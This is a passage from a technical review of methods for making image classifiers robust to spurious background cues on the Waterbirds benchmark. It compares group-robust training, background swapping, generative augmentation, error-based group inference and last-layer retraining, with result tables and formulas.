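In step 5, the method picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class, so it doesn't need background labels. Most landbird images have land backgrounds and most waterbird images have water backgrounds, so each bird is about equally likely to get either. This raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training images to about 11.6%.

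Roder and Schweighofer tested AutoBackSwap in the same experiment in which Group DRO failed without the 240 minority images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Extra labels used in training | Full training set | No minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Groups | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR (retrains the last layer) | Groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method | Exact outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
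| AutoBackSwap | Rough outlines of 287 birds | 93.0% | 92.2% |

On the full training set, AutoBackSwap leads DFR by 2.3 points, about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent. Without the minority images, AutoBackSwap loses less than a point, while DFR falls even lower than Group DRO. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's earlier method also edits foregrounds and backgrounds, but adds two terms to the loss.

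General-purpose editing did not help. ERM trained with blended images, pasted patches and altered colors scored 74.3% on the full set and 15.9% without the minority images. Swapping backgrounds therefore matters more than simply making the images more varied.

The quality of the filling matters less than the outlines. Replacing the generator with a simple fill, such as the average color of the background, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when annotators marked only the squares that lay entirely within the bird, probably because parts of the bird stayed in the "background". Marking too many squares did little harm.

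AutoBackSwap still benefited from group labels during tuning, because Roder and Schweighofer chose the hyperparameters of all methods partly by worst-group validation accuracy. They tuned on the full training set and reused the settings for the harder version.

### Generating the missing combinations

Users of AutoBackSwap have to know that the background is the problem. The method in *SAGE*, published in September 2026, is designed to find rare kinds of image automatically and generate more of them. It uses class labels but no group labels, even for choosing a model.

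It first sorts the images of each class into clusters of similar pictures, using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. On Waterbirds this gives about 180 clusters. On average, 93.7% of the images in a cluster have the same type of background. This is only modestly above the 86.0% that would result, on the same images, from putting all landbirds in one cluster and all waterbirds in another.

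The method then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Each cluster gets an invented word, which the model learns to associate with what the cluster's images have in common. A prompt that combines "waterbird" with the word for a cluster of birds in forests should produce a waterbird in a forest.

The method merges clusters whose words have become nearly identical and generates 4,795 new images, drawing more from rare clusters. Adding these images raises the share of waterbirds on land in the training set from 1.2% to 12.5%, according to an estimate based on the clusters. The method trains a classifier on the combined set with ERM, then generates a smaller set with the same number of images from each merged cluster and retrains the classifier's last layer on it.

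The experiments in *SAGE* separate the effects of these steps on Waterbirds:

| Training images | Images for retraining the last layer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 73.2% |
| Original and generic generated images | None | 70.5% |
| Original and targeted generated images | None | 77.5% |
| Original | Real training images, balanced by cluster | 80.8% |
| Original | Generated images, balanced by cluster | 85.9% |
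| Original and targeted generated images | Generated images, balanced by cluster | 89.5% |
| Original | Real validation images, balanced by group | 89.7% |

Most of the gain comes from retraining the last layer. Adding targeted images to the main training set gains 4.3 points without retraining, about the same as the standard deviation of 4.2 points between ERM runs, and 3.6 points with retraining. When the last layer was trained on real, group-balanced images in both cases, the generated training images added only 0.6 ± 1.0 points.

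The last row of the table is the most useful comparison for a practitioner. Retraining on 532 real images with group labels worked as well as the generative procedure, which took about 17 hours of GPU time to fine-tune the model and generate the main batch of images. The procedure is attractive mainly when nobody knows which groups to label, and even then it beats the best earlier method without group labels by only 0.8 points.

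*SAGE* also compares it with other generative methods. One of these, DDB, reached 93.0%, but it needs a separate tool to locate objects and a group-balanced validation set.

Nobody measured how often the images generated as waterbirds actually showed waterbirds. If the generator itself associates forests with landbirds, some of the new images could be mislabeled.

### Choosing images by what they show

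Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, select a small training set without using group labels to pick the images. Their October 2026 study uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an image's features as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each nonzero entry tends to correspond to a recurring visual pattern, or "concept", such as a beak or a branch. If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of concept $c$ in image $i$, a selected set $S$ has the score

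$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Big).$$

The logarithm gives more weight to rare concepts. Raising a concept's total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the score, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. The method repeatedly adds the image that increases the score most. It also gives each candidate some credit for concepts in similar images, so that it doesn't fill the set with unusual images.

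With 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images, this selection method gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%. Random selection gave 52.3%, and the best of nine other selection methods gave 61.0%. Training on the whole set gave 80.1%.

The selected images included many more exceptions to the background rule, 18.8% compared with 4.0% under random selection. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they drew images at random but matched the number from each group:

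| Selection of 10% of the images | Images that break the background rule | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four replacement backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, groups matched | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Difficult images, groups matched | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Easy images, groups matched | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Concept-based | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

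Matching the groups accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points that the concept-based method gains over random selection. The other 4.9 points are just under two standard errors if the errors are independent. In the last column, which counts birds that the model classified correctly on each of four new backgrounds, the concept-based method leads the matched random selection by only 2.3 points. Most of its benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from finding minority images without labels that identify them. The poor result for difficult images shows that the choice of images within each group also matters.

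The method does not replace group labels when these exist. Group subsampling reached 89.1% with fewer than half as many images, although Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned the training much more heavily. Zhang and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to choose how much credit to give similar images.

### Undoing the construction of Waterbirds

AutoBackSwap cuts the birds out of the Waterbirds images and pastes them onto either background with equal probability. With perfect outlines, this would be nearly the same as rerunning the script that made the dataset with 50% of birds on their matching background instead of 95%. The edited training images resemble the balanced test set, including the unnatural edges around the birds. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that the method works on ordinary photographs, where an animal casts a shadow or stands half hidden in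 grass.

Roder and Schweighofer partly answer this objection by testing on two datasets whose images were made entirely by image generators, so there is no pasting to undo. On Spawrious, which shows dogs in various landscapes, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 10 to 38 points higher than ERM's on five of the six versions and about equal on the easiest. On their own dataset of vehicles, AutoBackSwap scored 87.2% and ERM 9.5%. But they did not test the method on any dataset of unedited photographs. It also cannot address spurious attributes of the subject itself, such as gender in CelebA.

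Balancing and generation have better evidence from real photographs. On CelebA, whose face photographs are not composites, group subsampling still improved on a well-tuned ERM model by 5.9 points. In *SAGE*, the generative method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.6% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. The generated training images also helped more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, adding 18.5 points when the last layer was trained on real, group-balanced images.

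MetaShift, a closer counterpart to Waterbirds, consists of photographs in which the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes, while all the test animals appear with shelves. The method in *SAGE* raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1% and average accuracy from 77.4% to 82.3%. The test set has only 460 images, but a gain of 15 points is too large to be sampling error alone. On photographs of skin lesions, where hair and gel bubbles are the misleading cues, the method did better than ERM but scored only 57.8% on a measure where chance is 50%.

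Zhang and colleagues tested their selection method on NABirds, a set of bird photographs with natural backgrounds. When they selected 10% of the data, average accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 35.6% for random selection. One of the rare concepts was a human hand, which appears in 160 of the 23,929 training photographs. Random selection kept 20 of these, each showing a different kind of bird, while the concept-based method kept 60, showing 50 kinds. Accuracy on test photographs with a prominent hand rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. Those percentages would fit 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35, so this result may be based on very few photographs.

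## Methods that do without group labels on the training images

Group DRO, group reweighting and group subsampling all need the group label of every training image. Waterbirds includes these labels, but for other datasets someone usually has to add them by hand, and sometimes they can't be obtained at all. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, point out that people may decline to reveal their race or gender, and that a class of medical images may contain subtypes that nobody has recognized.

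### Mistakes as a stand-in for labels

A network that relies on the background misclassifies birds whose background is misleading, so its mistakes point to the minority groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* puts this into a formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images whose background matches the bird. Suppose the network's answer follows the background on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, at the same rate in every group. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the matching images and $1-\epsilon$ of the others, so

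$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{misclassified}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up about 72% of the mistakes but only 5% of the training set.

Methods that learn from the network's mistakes on training images have to identify those mistakes while it still makes them, because ERM with standard settings classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly after 300 epochs.

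### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), which has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, about 50 on Waterbirds.
2. Run it on the training set and collect the images it misclassifies. These form the *error set* $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each image in the error set $\lambda$ times and every other image once.
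4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM. This network is the final classifier.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary ERM.

*Just Train Twice* reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ERM and the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Group DRO. The method closes three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO without group labels on the training images. Its average accuracy is 93.3%, down from 97.3% for ERM.

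The error set is more mixed than the formula suggests. Combining the published rates with the group sizes gives an error set of about 257 images, broken down roughly as follows. The last column shows the mixture the second network would train on if $\lambda$ were 50, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of new training set |
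|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 14% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 26% | 20% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% | 44% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 2% | 21% |

More than half the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background is not misleading. This is probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the training set, which biases the first network toward predicting "landbird". That bias also explains why the network misclassifies 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 68 of the 184 landbirds on water, whereas the formula assumes equal error rates for the two groups.

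These seemingly irrelevant images help by correcting the imbalance between the classes. Without them, worst-group accuracy falls to 80.7%. The choice of images within each group hardly matters, since replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group gives a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. JTT thus seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, much as reweighting with known groups does, rather than by finding especially instructive images.

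Timing matters more. Worst-group accuracy is high when the first network trains for 40 to 60 epochs and drops outside that range. Refreshing the error set too often during the second round of training also lowers accuracy, from 88.6% with a refresh every 50 epochs to 77.1% with one every 10.

This may be why an older approach, CVaR DRO, reaches only 75.9%. It minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training images, those with the highest loss at that moment. This set keeps changing and at times includes as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed set includes nearly 90% of them.

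### Other ways of guessing the groups

JTT trains its two networks one after the other. The method in *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two side by side, and deliberately makes the first one biased. If $p$ is the probability that this helper network gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so images that the helper already gets right have the most influence on it. It becomes better and better at the easy rule and neglects the exceptions. The second network gives each image the weight

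$$\frac{\ell_{\text{helper}}}{\ell_{\text{helper}} + \ell_{\text{second}}},$$

where both losses are the usual negative logarithms. Suppose the helper gives the correct label of a landbird on land a probability of 90% and the second network gives it 70%. The weight is then 0.23. For a waterbird on land with probabilities of 10% and 50%, it is 0.77. The worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.0%.

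A second approach uses the network's features instead of its mistakes. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, argue that a network that does much worse on one part of a class than on another must have different features for the two, since its answer depends only on the features. Their method, GEORGE, trains a network with ERM, clusters the images of each class by their features, and then runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. On Waterbirds, one cluster always contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, although most of the images in it could be other waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 63.3% for ERM. GEORGE uses no group labels even for validation, so comparing this result with JTT's 86.7% is not fair.

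Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) starts from the principle that a good classifier should be the best one in every *environment*, meaning every set of conditions under which the data arose. It searches for the division of the training images into environments that makes the ERM network violate this principle most strongly. For a network that relies on backgrounds, a division into matching and mismatched images would do so. EIIL then applies Group DRO to the inferred environments. How well it performs on Waterbirds is uncertain. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) measured 77.2%, while two later papers list 87.3%.

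Correct-N-Contrast itself uses the first network's answers to choose pairs of images. For a waterbird that the first network called a waterbird, it picks other waterbirds that the network called landbirds, and trains a second network to give them similar features. It also picks landbirds that the network called waterbirds, and pushes their features away. The first group probably shares the bird but not the background, and the second shares the background but not the bird. If $z$ is the feature vector of the starting image, $z^+$ that of an image to pull closer and $z^-$ that of an image to push away, the loss for one pair is

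$$-\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^+/\tau)}{\sum_{m} \exp(z \cdot z^+_m/\tau) + \sum_{n} \exp(z \cdot z^-_n/\tau)},$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The second network learns to classify the images at the same time.

This gives a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%. The gain comes from how the pairs are chosen, because choosing them by class alone gives 62.3%, no better than ERM. Using the true backgrounds instead of the guesses gives 90.1%, only 1.6 points higher. The guesses, which came from the first network's output, were correct for 94.7% of the images.

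Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the features of two groups in a class are close together, the worst-group loss cannot be far above the average loss for that class. The theorem motivates the method but guarantees little on Waterbirds, because the bound includes a term for sampling error. For a group of 56 images at 95% confidence, that term alone is about 0.73 times the highest possible loss.

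### Labels for a tenth of the images

A project may be able to get group labels for some of its training images. Lokhande and colleagues kept the group labels of 508 Waterbirds images, only five of them from the smallest group. Their method, Worst-off DRO, assigns the other images to groups to make the worst-group loss as high as possible, while keeping each group's known share of the training set. In practice, it puts images with a high loss into small groups with a high weight. If the true assignment is among those allowed, the method minimizes an upper bound on the true Group DRO loss, so lowering this bound also limits the true loss.

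| Method | Group labels on training images | Accuracy on the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 60% |
| DRO on high-loss images | None | 65% |
| Group DRO on the labeled images only | 508 | 44% |
| Worst-off DRO | 508 | 65% |
| Group DRO | All 4,795 | 83% |

Discarding the unlabeled images is clearly a mistake. On Waterbirds, however, Worst-off DRO only matches a method that uses no group labels, so there is no sign that the 508 labels helped. It does better than that method on the three other datasets.

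### Three levels of supervision

Group DRO uses group labels in training and usually in validation. JTT, Learning from Failure and Correct-N-Contrast use them only in validation, to choose settings such as $\lambda$ and the number of epochs. GEORGE uses no group labels at either stage.

Results obtained with different levels of access to group labels should not be ranked together, because the validation group labels in Waterbirds are a substantial resource. The balanced validation set has 599 minority images, compared with 240 in the much larger training set.

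Some methods that need no group labels "in training" still fit part of the network to the group-labelled validation images. DFR retrains the last layer on them. *ProME* (2026) trains several candidate networks without group labels, fits a new last layer to each on group-balanced validation images, and keeps the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. A method that only tunes a few settings on the validation set gets much less information from the group labels, though both kinds of method belong to the same level.

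Comparisons can also change how much group information a method uses. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group validation accuracy to select the model for every method it tests, including those designed to need no group labels. This allows a fair comparison of the training procedures, but it doesn't show how the methods would perform in a project with no group labels, even for validation.

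### What happens without validation labels

Several papers have run the same method with and without group labels on the validation images. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Method | With validation group labels | Without | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 33.9 |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 13.9 |
| GEORGE, validation set weighted like the training set | 83.8% | 76.2% | 7.6 |
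| GEORGE, balanced validation set | 83.8% | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Optimal-transport reweighting (October 2026) | 90.9% | 89.3% | 1.6 |

The first three rows come from *Just Train Twice*, where the alternative to tuning with group labels was tuning for average accuracy. When tuned for average accuracy, JTT does worse than ERM tuned with group labels, which reaches 72.6%. Tuning for the average tends to select weaker regularization and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions.

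JTT doesn't need many labels, though. It still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images. It fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, which would contain only six or seven waterbirds on land.

GEORGE loses less because it uses clusters in place of the missing labels and selects the network with the best accuracy on its worst cluster. The two GEORGE rows differ only in how the validation images are weighted. Sohoni and colleagues normally weight them to restore the 95/5 mixture of the training set. When they left the validation set balanced, worst-group accuracy rose by 7.1 points, still without group labels.

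A balanced validation set is itself a form of supervision, and it is unusual. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that Waterbirds is the only one of the paper's four benchmarks with a distribution shift between the splits.

The effect is probably large for *ExMap*, which reports 92.5% without any group labels, slightly more than the 92.1% it lists for DFR with true labels. ExMap computes a heatmap for each validation image, showing which pixels influenced the ERM network's answer. It then clusters the heatmaps and retrains the last layer with the clusters as groups. Clusters of ordinary features do nearly as well, at 91.7%, although GEORGE reached only 76.2% when it used such clusters for Group DRO on the training images. Much of that difference may come from retraining on the validation set, where half the images are exceptions. On CelebA, whose validation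 set is as skewed as its training set, ExMap's 84.4% is below DFR's 86.9%.

### Two methods from 2026

The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, published in June 2026, keeps the inferred groups in the finished classifier. It first trains a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It then divides each class into an "easy" branch, for images the network got right, and a "hard" branch, for images it got wrong, and trains a separate output for each branch. It can repeat the division to build a deeper tree. A new image goes through all the branches, and the branch with the highest score determines the class. A user can also see whether the image resembled the easy or the hard examples.

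The hard branches received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, but they are still mixed. The hard waterbird branch also received about a tenth of the waterbirds on water. That group is so large that, in the training set, this tenth would outnumber the branch's waterbirds on land by more than two to one.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%. The method uses no group labels for training or tuning, but it sets the tree's depth by the worst branch's performance on the validation set, so it too may benefit from the balanced split. Its 86.1% on CelebA is more impressive because that advantage is absent there. ExMap scored 1.7 points lower, and GEORGE scored 53.7%.

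The October 2026 method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, called POTER, doesn't look at a network's mistakes at all. It compares the training images with a reference set, the 599 minority images from the validation set, using features from a network that has never trained on Waterbirds. *Optimal transport* is the cheapest way of moving one collection of points onto another. Here the cost of moving a training image to a reference image of the same class is the squared distance between their features. The solution gives each training image $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The weight of the image in training is proportional to

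$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. POTER then gives the two classes equal total weight, limits the largest weights, and trains once with ERM.

The average weight is 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. After weighting, waterbirds on land make up about 12% of the training mixture and landbirds on water about 24%, close to the shares in the JTT illustration above.

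Simply favoring training images near the reference set works much less well, at 76.7%. Many similar images can then all receive a high weight for being near the same few reference images, whereas optimal transport limits the total weight they can receive from those reference images.

Both papers compare their methods with older ones, mostly by copying published results. The October table also includes AFR and LEIA, which adjust the last stage of a trained network. All figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The POTER result without group labels comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

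| Method | Group labels used | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | not listed |
| POTER | Validation | not listed | 90.9% |
| LEIA | Validation | not listed | 90.7% |
| AFR | Validation | not listed | 90.4% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | not listed |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 83.8% |
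| ExMap | None | 92.5% | not listed |
| POTER without group labels | None | not listed | 89.3% |
| Tree of easy and hard branches | None | 88.0% | not listed |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | not listed |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 62.6% |

JTT is no longer among the best methods with the same access to group labels. Its two figures differ because the October table uses a rerun by Zhang and colleagues instead of the original result. The leading methods with validation labels perform about as well as Group DRO. POTER, LEIA and AFR are too close to rank, since they are half a point apart and the standard error on 642 images is over a point.

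POTER's advantage is clearer when training labels are wrong. A mislabeled image looks like a mistake by the network, so JTT copies it along with the real exceptions. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong, about 480 images are mislabeled, while only 240 are in the minority groups. JTT's worst-group accuracy falls from 84.6% to 56.5% at that rate, and to 2.7% when 30% of the labels are wrong. POTER's worst-group accuracy is still 85.3% at 30%, but it has a clean validation set to compare against. When 30% of the labels in its reference set are wrong instead, its accuracy falls to 82.5%.

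### When bird and background always agree

All these methods need the training set to contain some exceptions to the correlation, even if nobody has labeled them, but very few can be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested methods on colored digits whose color matched the class 99.5% of the time, leaving about 13 images for each mismatched combination. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%, JTT 74.5% and Correct-N-Contrast 77.4%.

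With no exceptions, the problem changes in kind. Suppose every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. A rule that looks at the bird and a rule that looks at the background then give the same answer on every training image $x_i$. For any weights $w_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\text{bird rule}(x_i), y_i) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell(\text{background rule}(x_i), y_i).$$

When the training labels fit the background, water or land, as well as they fit the bird, no reweighting can favor one rule over the other. This is true whether the weights come from Group DRO, a list of misclassified images or optimal transport. Theorists call this a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that the data do not determine which rule is correct.

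The inference methods therefore fail when $\rho = 1$. The formula for the share of minority images among the mistakes then gives zero for any $\epsilon$ above zero, so JTT would copy images that are hard to classify for some other reason, such as those of small or blurred birds. Correct-N-Contrast explicitly assumes at least one training image from every group.

Roder and Schweighofer's version of Waterbirds, which leaves out the 240 minority images, is fully correlated in this sense. Group DRO and DFR did worse on it than ERM, even with correct group labels for the remaining images. Roder and Schweighofer did not test JTT or the other methods that infer group labels, but those methods estimate the same labels, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

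ERM's worst-group accuracy of 33.4% is well above the 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. The training labels cannot account for the network's tendency to use the bird rather than the background, which most plausibly comes from pretraining on ImageNet, where the network learned to recognize many kinds of animal.

The background-swapping method AutoBackSwap succeeded in the same experiment because the bird was marked in some of the images. These marks supplied the missing information about which part of the picture the label describes.

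Another approach, used in *Agree to Disagree*, is to train several networks that all fit the training labels but have to disagree on new, unlabeled images. One might then use the background and another the bird. The paper's Waterbirds experiment uses the standard 95% correlation, so it does not test the extreme case. Even if the approach produced both networks, someone would still have to decide which had learned the intended task. They could do this by testing both on a few labeled pictures of gulls in a forest.

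## Correcting a model after training

Most of the methods so far change how the whole network is trained. Another option is to train with plain ERM, accept that the network relies on the background, and correct it afterwards. This works well on Waterbirds because the network already encodes most of what it needs to recognize the birds.

### The same birds on a gray background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary test images and then on the same birds against plain gray. These are the worst-group accuracies:

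| Training images | Ordinary test images | Same birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background misclassifies about a quarter of its worst group. On images with the background removed, it does nearly as well as a network trained only on birds against gray. The same is true even of a network trained without any birds on the wrong background.

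The network in the last row could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds, yet it scores only 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar surroundings can apparently lower accuracy even when a classifier has learned no spurious correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without the bird, which showed that the network now relied too much on the bird. A general preference for simple backgrounds therefore can't fully explain what happens on Waterbirds.

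The last layer of the network offers a better one. It turns the 2,048 features $z_j$ of an image into a score,

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_j z_j + b,$$

where a positive score means "waterbird". Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score of an ordinary image is close to the score of the bird alone plus the score of the background alone. Suppose a gull contributes +2 and a bamboo forest −3. The total is −1, and the network answers "landbird". If the last layer gave the background a fifth of its present weight, the total would be +1.4 and the answer would be correct, with no change to how the network processes the picture.

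### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which appeared in earlier sections as a baseline, makes this correction. Kirichenko and colleagues apply it to Waterbirds as follows:

1. Train the network with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Freeze it, discard the last layer, and save the 2,048 features of every image in the validation set.
3. Draw 133 validation images from each of the four groups, 532 in total, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
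4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Step 4 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{2048} |w_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The first term is the usual loss. The second is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It matters because there are almost four times as many weights as images, so a linear classifier could fit all 532 images perfectly using accidental features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy is 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

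The strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refit on the whole validation set. Averaging the ten sets of weights produces a single layer of the ordinary size, and has the same effect as averaging the ten scores because the score is linear in the weights.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Training-weighted average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the error rate roughly tripled on images with the training set's mix of groups. DFR can still work well when the first stage produces a poor network. With one choice of training settings, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1%, and refitting its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

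Retraining more of the network doesn't help. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced validation images gave 35.6%, because a few hundred images are far too few for learning useful visual features.

### Which images the refit uses

DFR's 92.9% is slightly above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Group DRO, but DFR fits its last layer to the validation images, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. The 1.5-point difference is also only about one standard error.

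Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled images should use them to improve the model instead of only tuning on them. That is sound advice for a practitioner. For comparing methods, their other versions of DFR are more informative:

| Training of the frozen network | Images for the refit | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | No refit | 74.9% | 98.1% |
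| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | Training | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without minority groups | Training | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet only | Validation | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds only | Validation | 53.9% | 62.6% |

Every refit in the table uses equal numbers of images from each group. For the training set, that means 56 images per group in each draw, as in group subsampling. Refitting on training images instead of validation images lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points but raises average accuracy by 2.8 points, so someone who expects mostly ordinary images might well prefer it.

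On CelebA, refitting on training images is much worse, at 80.7% compared with 88.3%, but it reaches 89.0% if the network has never trained on the blond men before the refit. Memorization would explain this, because a network that has already fitted an unusual training image may give it features that make it easy to classify, and the refit then learns little from it.

The fourth row of the table also helps explain why DFR's worst-group accuracy fell to 15.1% when Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority images altogether. Kirichenko and colleagues removed them from the first stage only, and got 89.9%. The network seems able to learn its features without the minority images, but the last layer has to be trained on them to learn which features to rely on.

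Later methods try to find those exceptions with fewer group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe one of them, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Qiu and others (2023). AFR withholds a random part of the training set from the first stage, then refits the last layer on that part, giving more weight to images with a high loss. Just Train Twice works on the same principle, but in AFR the network can't have memorized the withheld images. AFR is the method listed at 90.4% in the previous section. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes a method intended, like ExMap, to avoid group annotation altogether.

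### How much comes from pretraining

In the table above, a network that has never trained on Waterbirds reaches 88.7% with a new last layer. That is close to the results of many specialized robustness methods, which raises the question of what those methods add.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out. They trained one ResNet-50 with ERM and another with Group DRO, then refitted the last layer of both on balanced validation images:

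| Training method | Worst group before the refit | Worst group after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's large advantage disappears once the last layer is refit. Its best runs didn't improve at all, which suggests their last layer was already close to the best one for those features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO helps mainly by weighting the features better, and they found much the same for reweighting by group or class.

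Strong regularization seems to work in the same way. A moderate L2 penalty improved ERM's worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refit, but after the refit, networks trained with no penalty did about as well as any. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs a strong penalty or early stopping. These may be necessary to get a good last layer from ordinary training, but unnecessary if that layer is refit separately.

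The choice of pretrained network matters much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds with ERM. Before the refit, many had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their average accuracy. After it, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy on the training mixture. The best result was 97.2%, from ConvNext Large, a newer and larger network than ResNet-50. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and then on ordinary ImageNet.

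A version of ConvNext Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% with a new last layer before any training on Waterbirds, and 94.3% afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues note that many bird types in Waterbirds are categories in ImageNet-22k. The network had therefore already been trained to tell such birds apart, and training on the 4,795 Waterbirds images added little. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

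I would put more weight on this warning than on any ranking of methods that start from different networks.

When both models are refit, switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt Large raises worst-group accuracy by more than most of the leading robustness methods differ from one another.

Pretraining also helps reconcile DFR with a theoretical result that seems to contradict it. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer network trained with ERM quickly learns the spurious feature and barely changes its initial representation of the reliable one. A network that starts from random weights therefore barely learns to recognize the bird, but a pretrained network can already have good bird features that training leaves almost unchanged.

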